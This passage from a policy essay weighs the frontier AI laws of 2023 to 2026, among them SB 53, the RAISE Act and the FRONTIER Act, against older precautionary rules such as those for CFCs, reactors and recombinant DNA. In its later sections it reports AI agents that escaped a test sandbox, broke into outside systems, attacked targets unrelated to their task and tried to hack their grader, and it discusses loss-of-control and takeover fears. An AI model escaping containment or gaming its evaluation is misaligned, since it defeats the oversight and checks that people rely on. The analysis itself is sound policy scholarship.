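Leaded petrol fits this account well. The 1926 committee recommended further study, but the government let sales resume without waiting for it and left the testing to the manufacturer. A temporary limit on sales and an independent study might have revealed the problem decades earlier, even with the same few companies and the same chemistry.

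But regulators cannot always choose a good strategy. Morone and Woodhouse concede that recombinant DNA was the easiest of their cases because its hazard was the easiest to contain and test. They attribute the different fates of recombinant DNA and nuclear power to this difference. The worst of their cases is the greenhouse effect. Scientists had clearly warned about it, but no government had gone beyond research when the book appeared in 1988. Morone and Woodhouse blame this largely on the expense of replacing fossil fuels, which is a circumstance and not a failure of strategy.

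They also gave circumstances too much weight when they wrote about ozone. They called cooperative international action "improbable" because countries had such different reasons to act, although two dozen countries had signed the Montreal Protocol the year before the book came out. The diplomats had started with a treaty that required almost nothing and tightened the rules later. Good strategy can evidently overcome some bad circumstances, but only if someone has the authority and a reason to carry it out.

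### The conditions that survive

Comparisons within a single hazard are better evidence than the table because fewer other circumstances differ. The strongest of these comparisons support the claim that low cost to the people who must obey a rule matters. European governments resisted a spray can ban that would have hurt their own producers, and the ozone treaty ended the use of CFCs faster than that of methyl bromide, which had no profitable replacement.

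A control point can help, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for early rules. The laser protocol did without one, and officials had one for leaded petrol but did not use it. A control point did make a difference to recombinant DNA, where scientists with government grants had to follow the guidelines and private companies did not.

A credible scientific warning is probably necessary, almost by definition, since nobody writes a rule against a hazard that no one has described. But it is a poor predictor, because the warnings about lead, asbestos and the greenhouse effect were also credible and did not lead to early rules. The lack of an entrenched industry probably helps, but governments restricted CFCs despite an entrenched industry. Alarm from insiders and fear of harsher rules each helped in some cases, but neither is common enough to be a general condition. With leaded petrol, fear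 of harsher rules worked against a law.

The effect of having few actors is harder to judge. Almost every success involved only a few, and an activity is easier to monitor when few take part. But Mancur Olson's argument about lobbying also applies here, because three companies can organise against a rule much more easily than three thousand can. Having few actors probably helps most when the precaution is cheap enough for them to accept.

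## Are the frontier AI laws of 2023 to 2026 rules made ahead of disaster?

Since 2023 the European Union, China, South Korea, the US government and several American states have made rules for the most capable AI models, which only a handful of companies build. Many of the rules address disasters that have not happened, such as an epidemic that someone starts with a chatbot's help. These rules resemble the reactor rules and the recombinant DNA guidelines in timing. But most of them require companies to publish plans and report accidents, and let the companies decide when a model is safe enough to release.

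### What the rules require

Most of the rules identify frontier models by *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The usual threshold is 10²⁶ operations. Ten thousand chips, each doing a million billion operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach it.

President Joe Biden used that threshold in an executive order of October 2023. Companies training a larger model had to tell the government what they were doing, how they protected the model from theft and what their safety tests had found. They did not have to wait for a reply. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

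The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is more demanding. It treats a general-purpose model as a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can tell a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying parts of the Act, mainly those on high-risk uses such as hiring, but not these duties.

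In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous and that the bill could give people a false sense of security. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as a milder version.

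SB 53 mainly requires companies to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which explains how they decide whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe and what they will do if it could. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaped its developer's or user's control. Companies must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a model. Every three months or so, they must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from models they use internally. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

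Amendments in March 2026 brought New York's RAISE Act largely into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul thought the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and she signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to change it. New York still gives companies less time to report a critical safety incident, 72 hours compared with fifteen days in California.

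South Korea's AI Basic Act requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and to monitor accidents. China's rules on generative AI require companies to complete a security assessment and file with the regulator before offering the public a service that could influence opinion, which in practice covers most chatbots.

| Measure | Whom it covers | When it binds | Main penalty |
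|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | Models above 10²⁶ operations | October 2023 to January 2025 | Penalties under a 1950 defence production law |
| China's generative AI rules | Services offered to the public | From August 2023 | Suspension of the service |
| EU AI Act | Models above 10²⁵ operations, and others the Commission names | From August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
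| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Models above 10²⁶ operations that meet further criteria | From January 2026, with a grace period for fines | 30 million won, about $20,000 |
| California's SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million | From January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | From January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

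### Disclosure and permission

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue wants to release a model in New York in February 2027. The company's tests suggest that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon.

Like a licence, a current disclosure statement must be on file before the company can operate in the state. Under New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the text of the amended Act, the statement identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and its contacts, but does not address whether the model is safe. The company must also publish a summary of its test results by the day it releases the model, though it may remove details that would endanger security.

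If the company promised in its framework to withhold a model like this one, releasing it would break the law, and the attorney general could seek up to $1 million for a first violation, or 0.05 per cent of the company's revenue. However, the company wrote the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within thirty days. The Act therefore makes a company's promises enforceable but does not set how cautious they must be.

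American reactors could not operate until the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) licensed them, whereas a model can go on sale without any action by New York's officials. Even the AEC's disputed permit for the Fermi reactor did not allow its owners to run it.

The EU's law falls between these two. Developers must reduce the risks as well as describe them, and the Commission can intervene, but developers do not need its approval before releasing a model. South Korea also requires developers to reduce risks, but a $20,000 fine is unlikely to deter any company that can afford to train a frontier model.

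China's system comes closest to requiring permission, but it mostly addresses different hazards, such as banned political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy. It also does not cover models that a company develops but does not offer to the public, so it would not prevent an accident inside a laboratory.

In September 2025, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill much more like reactor licensing. Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) explains that the bill would keep an advanced system off the market until it met safety criteria under a testing programme at the Department of Energy. That department inherited the AEC's weapons laboratories. Congress has not passed the bill.

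Disclosure can still prevent harm indirectly. SB 53 prohibits companies from misleading the public about catastrophic risk and from punishing employees for reporting a serious danger. Incident reports could also give officials the evidence to write stricter rules, which is the kind of learning that Morone and Woodhouse recommend.

But the state laws define incidents so narrowly that some near misses will go unreported, even though these are the least harmful accidents to learn from. In California and New York, a loss of control or the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model escaped and broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone, the incident might count under a separate clause on models that deceive their developers, but only if the deception showed a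 materially higher risk of catastrophe.

### The federal proposals of 2026

In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) notes that officials had spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI. The administration's attitude changed after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks, in April 2026. In early June, Trump signed an order setting up federal reviews of new frontier models, which are voluntary for companies.

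Days later Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish frameworks and imposed penalties of up to $1 million a day. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would also have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years.

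In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes three tiers of requirements. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model and tell a new Commerce Department official about critical safety incidents. A company that had spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years and taken in more than $50 million would also need a framework and an annual outside audit. One that had spent at least $10 billion and taken in more than $5 billion would have to hire a licensed independent organisation to continually assess whether the company was controlling catastrophic risks well enough.

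If this organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. At a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order. A company that disobeyed could owe up to $10 million a day.

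Under the FRONTIER Act, a loss of control or a theft of weights would count as an incident even without an injury, which would close the gap in the state laws. But the act would also bar states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties for catastrophic risk. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that no AI bill approved by a committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September.

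Senate negotiators were meanwhile drafting a bill that would require companies to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. It would let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described these terms from a Reuters report in September, when no text was public. The negotiators had not agreed on how much power the government should have or who should run the tests.

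On 19 November three House members published an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act. It includes incident reporting, penalties and emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. States could adopt stricter rules (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text.

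By early December Congress had passed none of these proposals.

### What had gone wrong before each law

The three hazards in SB 53's definition of a catastrophe have different histories, so each has to be dated separately. Biden's 2023 executive order had already listed all three as reasons to monitor a model.

| Hazard | First serious warning | First known harm | First rule | Hazard measured | Verdict |
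|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | By 2023 | None known | 2023 | Not yet | Before any harm |
| Cyberattacks carried out mostly by AI | 2018 | 2025 | 2023 | Partly | Before any known harm |
| Loss of control | 1960 | 2026 | 2023 | Not yet | Before any known harm |

In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people might be unable to stop a machine in time if it acted faster than they could follow. He argued that they should therefore be sure it had the purpose they really wanted.

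By October 2023, police had already arrested innocent people after facial recognition software misidentified them, and criminals were using AI-cloned voices for fraud. The AI Act's rules on particular uses of AI, such as policing and hiring, are partly a reaction to harms like these. Neither the Act's duties for the most capable models nor Biden's order was a reaction to any known catastrophe.

More harm had been reported by the time Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. A month earlier, Anthropic had reported that a criminal had used its model Claude to steal data from at least seventeen organisations and extort them. In November it reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about thirty targets. Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December. Both state laws therefore came after some harm from cyberattacks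 but before a disaster, and before any known harm from the other two hazards.

California's law on companion chatbots dealt with a more familiar danger than SB 53 and, unlike SB 53, was a reaction to deaths. It requires operators to have a plan for users who talk about suicide. When Newsom signed it in October 2025, two weeks after SB 53, the parents of several teenagers who had killed themselves were already suing AI companies.

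In July 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing escaped from its *sandbox*, an isolated environment meant to keep it away from other computers. It broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models. Anthropic later warned that its own models had also broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*).

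In the same week, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act cited the escape as the kind of incident that should not be kept secret. On 23 July, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). The founders of a new House caucus on AI safety, which had 26 members including seven Republicans, were still citing the incident in November.

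The break-in caused harm, but it was not a disaster in the sense used for the older cases, since it caused no known injuries and had not yet produced a law. Like the Antarctic ozone hole, it gave politicians something real to respond to. The FRONTIER Act is only partly a response to it. Obernolte and Trahan's draft already covered loss of control in June, and the revised text is dated 22 July, so they can hardly have written most of it that week. The SAFE AI outline is more clearly a reaction, because one of its sponsors, Sara Jacobs, justified it by pointing to models that hack other companies' systems.

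If Congress passes one of these bills before anything worse happens, the law will be early in the weaker sense, like the American reactor rules.

### Are the laws too early?

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises the most practical doubt, in a review of a federal framework that OpenAI proposed. The framework's main requirements include evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, which rely on methods that do not yet exist and must be developed before companies can be tested.

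This makes early audits likely to be poor, but it is a weak reason to put off legislation. The AEC began licensing reactors before it had detailed standards, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would work in a similar way. An organisation that wanted to assess developers would have to propose its own methods and explain how it would keep them up to date. It would lose its licence if the technology made those methods obsolete.

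That would require officials who could tell a good method from a bad one. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the government probably wouldn't have them. The new official would do nearly all the work that the June draft gave to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's existing AI testing body. The center has recently lost senior staff. The AEC, by contrast, could call on most of the country's nuclear experts.

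Other critics have worried about smaller firms. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in 2024 that SB 1047 would harm start-ups, universities and developers who share their models openly, because the original developer could be liable for what other people did with a model. SB 53 largely answers this objection. A company with less than $500 million in revenue only has to publish basic facts about a frontier model, such as its intended uses, and report serious incidents. Very few small companies could afford to train such a model.

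Protecting small firms may leave some dangerous models unregulated later. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might also pose catastrophic risks one day, and that this might require another law. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If engineers find ways to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, some of those models will fall outside the rules.

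### Are they too weak?

The opposite complaint is that none of this amounts to precaution. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that the FRONTIER Act would let a developer decide whether to release a dangerous model, even though the developer has a strong incentive to release it. The bill would count a company's risk controls as adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The company would make that judgement first, and an independent organisation would check it only for the very largest developers.

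The group credits the bill with letting the government halt a model. But the government would first have to show that a catastrophe was present or impending, and it could not restrict a model on those grounds in any other way. The AEC's advisers objected to the Fermi reactor because too little was known, not because they thought it was about to melt down. Under a licensing system, such uncertainty is a reason to wait, but under the FRONTIER Act the developer could usually continue despite it.

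The override of state laws divides people who otherwise want federal rules. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in a statement quoted by Roll Call that the June draft would turn the minimum set by the states into a federal maximum. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework yet proposed but would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed the override. The July bill narrowed it. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date. However, the override no longer expires after three years.

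SB 53 and the RAISE Act are weak, as critics say. Neither law will stop a company from releasing a dangerous model if the company writes a permissive framework and follows it honestly. But the laws could still lead to stricter rules. The Vienna Convention of 1985 set no limits on CFCs, and two years later governments agreed to halve them.

But the governments at Vienna had promised to keep negotiating, whereas New York's officials only have to publish a yearly report, starting in January 2028, with any changes they recommend to the law. If Congress passes the FRONTIER Act before then, in the form in which it was introduced, the state may no longer have the power to adopt those changes.

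## Which of the conditions does advanced AI meet?

The AI laws in force leave most safety decisions to the companies. Whether governments go further before a disaster will depend partly on the conditions that helped or hindered older rules, such as a credible warning, a small number of actors, a control point and a cheap precaution. Advanced AI clearly meets some of these conditions, but it meets others only for certain measures or for a few months at a time.

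### Warnings without one agreed mechanism

Few technologies have had such alarming warnings from the people building them. In 2023 the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of several AI companies signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down.

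*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had done what Amodei found disturbing: they attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, more capable agents that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals the same day, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

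The biologists who signed the Berg letter in 1974 also warned about their own work, but they stopped the experiments that worried them, while the AI companies have kept going. In November Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that stopping or pausing would be "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. An outsider could reasonably wonder how worried these companies are, though people can believe a race is dangerous and still feel unable to leave it.

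Many Americans are worried too. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 73 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent at about the right pace and 8 per cent too slowly (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

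In the Quinnipiac poll, 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent wanted companies to slow down. 86 per cent supported independent safety standards, even if the standards slowed development. The question did not mention losing money or jobs, so it is a weak test of what people would give up. In the 1970s, by contrast, worried Americans stopped buying CFC spray cans before any federal ban took effect.

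There is no agreed account of how AI would cause harm. Rowland and Molina could explain the threat to the ozone layer with a short cycle of chemical reactions, and the National Academy of Sciences could estimate the damage within a range. The warnings about AI cover several hazards. Semafor reports that another of Amodei's essays named three: AI seizing power, autocratic states using it for repression, and individuals making biological weapons. A rule against one of these may do little about the others, since a model that refuses to help make a biological weapon might still escape from a test environment. The public is also divided. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52 per cent worried more about people using AI to do harm, and 33 per cent about AI acting by itself.

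Experts who agree that the danger is serious still disagree about what would reduce it. Amodei thinks the right choices could make the risks "very small". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that this would take many years of slower development, because researchers are not close to knowing how to make AI safe once it far surpasses people. The biologists at Asilomar also had to guess at the size of their hazard, and they still agreed on rules. Early rules are therefore possible without agreement on what would reduce the danger, but it is harder to decide what they should require.

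AI clearly meets the condition of a vivid warning. It only partly meets the condition that experts understand how the damage would happen. They understand it best for cyberattacks, because AI systems have already done on a small scale what people fear.

### Few leaders and many followers

Few powerful technologies have as few leading developers as advanced AI. On 29 September 2026 President Trump met the leaders of the American AI industry at the White House, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed a one-page safety accord that he called "morally binding", as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

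These developers are also close rivals. Amodei says that the American companies at the frontier are "rarely more than a few months apart", so a company that pauses can quickly lose its place. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a theoretical model by Stafford and colleagues in which technology races are particularly dangerous when competitors are closely matched. In that model, spending more on safety can increase the risk, because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner.

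The best *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind the leading American models. *AI #173*, a newsletter issue from mid-2026, mentions a test of 36 puzzles in which Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with the Chinese model GLM 5.2 ahead of the other open-weight models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (May 2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year. They had not quite done so by late 2026, but a lag of some months leaves little time to pass a law.

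The number of actors a rule must cover depends on when it applies. When a dangerous ability first appears, only a few companies have it. A year later, anyone with suitable computers may be able to download a model with the same ability, and nobody can recall the copies. A rule that covers only the leading companies would still be useful, because it could give other people time to prepare, for example by repairing software that the new models could attack.

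Recombinant DNA methods also spread from a few laboratories to many, but by then tests had shown that the main hazard was small. Nobody has shown this for AI. At the frontier, AI meets the condition of having few actors, but only for a short time with each new ability.

### Chips as a control point

Training a frontier model takes a very large number of advanced chips in a data centre that is hard to hide. Hatz found several writers who compare these chips with the uranium and plutonium that governments already control.

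Horinger, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates its size from satellite images, a model of how much power its cooling equipment can support, company disclosures and information about chip supply. In November 2026 the site had about as much computing power as 81,000 H100s, a common Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit. It could supply its computers with 170 megawatts and had cost about $6.4 billion. That month, Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) reported that Horinger had about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. This implies that Colossus 2 had the equivalent of more than a million H100s.

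China cannot easily catch up by making more chips of its own. AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, and in another analysis Epoch AI finds that Nvidia has 73 times as much of it to use in 2026 as Huawei does. It expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese factories expand. Over the same period, however, it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two ratios gives Nvidia a lead in total output of roughly 200 to 1 in 2026 and still about 100 to 1 in 2028:

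11 × 9 = 99

Similarly, the Council on Foreign Relations calculates that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would produce less than half as much as Nvidia.

The United States could give much of this advantage away. The Council estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until at least 2028. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* points out that the American government also does not know how China uses the computing power it already has. It recommends rules that would make sellers identify their customers, as banks must.

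Export controls also serve a different purpose from reactor licences. The Atomic Energy Commission could withhold reactor fuel from an operator whose safety plans it disliked. Export controls determine which countries can buy chips, but they do not require the buyer to test its models. Inside the United States, a company can fill a data centre with chips and train a frontier model without permission. Export controls are also less useful once a model exists, because running a copy takes far fewer chips than training the original.

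AI therefore has a better physical control point than most of the older cases. Officials also had one for leaded petrol but did not use it. Since 1977, American law has required the Environmental Protection Agency to act on threats to the ozone layer before it has proof of harm. No American agency has a similar duty to act on threats from AI.

### Cheap tests and expensive delay

Some precautions, such as testing models, reporting accidents and letting outsiders watch, cost an AI company very little. Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, an arrangement that Amodei compares to the supervisors some regulators place inside banks. The White House accord also calls for outside evaluators. Their salaries would be small next to the billions of dollars the companies spend on computers. Judging by the older cases, we should expect rules requiring such precautions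 to come early, and the state laws on disclosure fit that expectation.

Delay is more expensive. In November Amodei proposed a compulsory waiting period of "perhaps 60 to 90 days" for any frontier model significantly more capable than earlier ones. During the wait, the company could not use the model to improve future models, and a government agency could extend the wait substantially. By itself, the wait would not stop the company from selling the model, so it would cost less than a ban on release. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a reactor.

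Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version, which could get longer over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. It wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches its developers' intentions.

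Two groups have estimated what such waiting periods would achieve. Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, which has built a computer model of how AI speeds up AI research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

| Waiting period | Delay to fully automated AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automating nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
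|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days, or 60 to 90 for Lifland | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

The delays can be longer than the wait because each new AI model has to wait in turn. They are still fairly short because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. On Lifland's figures, the six-week postponement would delay dangerous abilities by two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. All these numbers are very uncertain and not independent, because they come from one forecasting model. But they are far below the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped to gain when he called for a slowdown in September.

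A delay of years would probably be very expensive for the companies. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that a securities filing in November disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Anthropic presumably needs better models to earn that money back. DuPont's position in 1986 was almost the opposite, because it had spare factories and a product that was no longer very profitable.

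A company loses less by delaying if its rivals delay too. In July 2026, high-ranking employees of several AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, and the usual solution is an agreement. But six days after Amodei's September essay, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company. They argued that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, and that this would make their subscriptions less valuable.

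The subscribers do not object to a company slowing down on its own. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation. Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked the government to mediate talks between the companies, "or at least enable" them. The biologists of 1974 could organise a moratorium by letter because they were not selling anything to the public. For AI companies, a law would be legally safer than a private agreement, even if both required the same delay.

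An American law would not bind China, and Trump has opposed slowing down because he fears that China will gain an advantage. Amodei answers that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back, such as chip controls. Mowshowitz (2026) accepts this answer in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Lifland thinks the American lead allows only short delays, nowhere near the years of slowdown he considers necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement.

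AI meets the condition that precautions require little sacrifice in the case of testing and reporting, and perhaps a delay of a few weeks, but not a delay of years. The United States expected to gain from cutting CFCs even if it acted alone. A short delay to AI models may be similar, since it would reduce the American lead only slightly. A long delay is more like the Kyoto Protocol, because much of its value would depend on countries that had not agreed to it.

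### Looking for a substitute

Nobody sells a substitute that does most of what a frontier model does but lacks its hazards. The closest may be last year's model, which is almost as useful for many tasks and has been around longer for people to discover its faults. A customer who had to use it for a few more months would lose much less than the company that wanted to sell the new one.

That makes it a poor substitute from the companies' point of view. Unlike DuPont with its replacements for CFCs, an AI company cannot charge more for an older model. Amodei hopes that companies will compete on safety. He says other companies become much more interested in one of Anthropic's safety practices when several recruits tell them they chose Anthropic because of it. This may well spread good practices that require little sacrifice, but it is much less likely to persuade a company to give up its lead.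 AI therefore meets this condition only weakly.

### How scholars draw the comparison

Scholars have been comparing AI with older technologies for more than a decade. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, considers nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and suggests that different kinds of AI need different models:

- If AI could do broad harm, takes great resources and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor, it may suit an international system like the one for nuclear technology.
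- If it is easy to obtain but still very dangerous, the rules for genetic engineering may be a better guide.
- If it poses little risk, it may need no more than the light governance of the internet.

Vermeer advises caution about copying the way governments handled encryption. Categories based on earlier technologies are useful, but a frontier model may not stay in one of them. It resembles nuclear technology while only a few companies can train such a model, and starts to resemble genetic engineering once an open-weight model can do the same things.

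Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison object that AI has many more uses than nuclear weapons, is harder to detect, involves more private companies and changes faster. Hatz replies that comparing two different technologies can still supply concepts, identify mistakes to avoid and make ambitious ideas easier to discuss.

The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under an international organisation, but the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that rivals will not think an AI agreement fair if it locks in one country's lead. That is a problem for any plan to use the American advantage in chips as leverage.

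Hatz's defence works if the aim is to find ideas or avoid errors. It does not help much in predicting whether early rules for AI will succeed, because a prediction from older cases does depend on how similar those cases are to AI.

Grace's 2015 history of Asilomar describes a fairly successful case. Grace also studied the physicist Leo Szilard's attempt in 1939 to persuade his colleagues to keep their discoveries about nuclear fission secret. According to Hatz, Grace found that Szilard had "at best limited or ambiguous success".

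*Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, by Aidinoff and Kaiser in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how the secrecy backfired. The Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov and his colleagues noticed that papers on fission had become scarce in an American journal. They took this as confirmation that a bomb was possible and pressed Moscow harder to take the idea seriously.

Aidinoff and Kaiser also argue that scientists' restraint was only a small part of what made recombinant DNA governable. On the evening in June 1976 when the National Institutes of Health (NIH) announced its guidelines, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on the research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The city set up a review board, which met in public twice a week that autumn and questioned the scientists about their plans. In February 1977 the council adopted an ordinance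 that went beyond the federal rules, including by requiring regular laboratory inspections. Biotechnology companies flourished in Cambridge afterwards, so the extra scrutiny evidently did not drive the industry away.

From this and other cases, Aidinoff and Kaiser conclude that experts cannot adequately police themselves, that people outside the research community must take part in oversight, and that reviews must be repeated. They may underrate the 1974 moratorium, which held until rules replaced it. But it lasted only a few months, and the scientists who followed it had little money at stake.

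The AI companies' position is harder to trust. Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing" when they signed the White House accord. The same day, according to Basu, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

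### Does AI break the pattern?

A single general-purpose AI model can write software, tutor a child and help plan an attack, so a government cannot ban it as neatly as it could ban an aerosol spray. Gene splicing is a closer precedent because it was also a general method, and NIH dealt with that by putting the strictest limits on the most hazardous experiments. AI laws can similarly concentrate on the most capable models and a few kinds of catastrophe. This is harder than it was for biologists, because a laboratory knows which DNA it is using, while an AI company may discover what a model can do only after training it.

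The argument from speed is stronger. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as very slow compared with AI. He notes that AI models could hardly write a sensible line of code four years earlier, and that they now do most of the programming at the big AI companies. By comparison, governments took thirteen years to get from the first warning about CFCs to the Montreal Protocol.

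Some older rules did come faster. Biologists agreed to a moratorium about a year after hearing of the first gene-splicing experiments, and governments can now tighten the ozone treaty without ratifying it again. A similar procedure would let an AI regulator change its tests or lengthen a waiting period without a new law. But members of the ozone treaty still get six months' notice of a change, and Amodei said AI agents might become able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. If he is even roughly right, the ozone treaty's procedure would be slow for AI.

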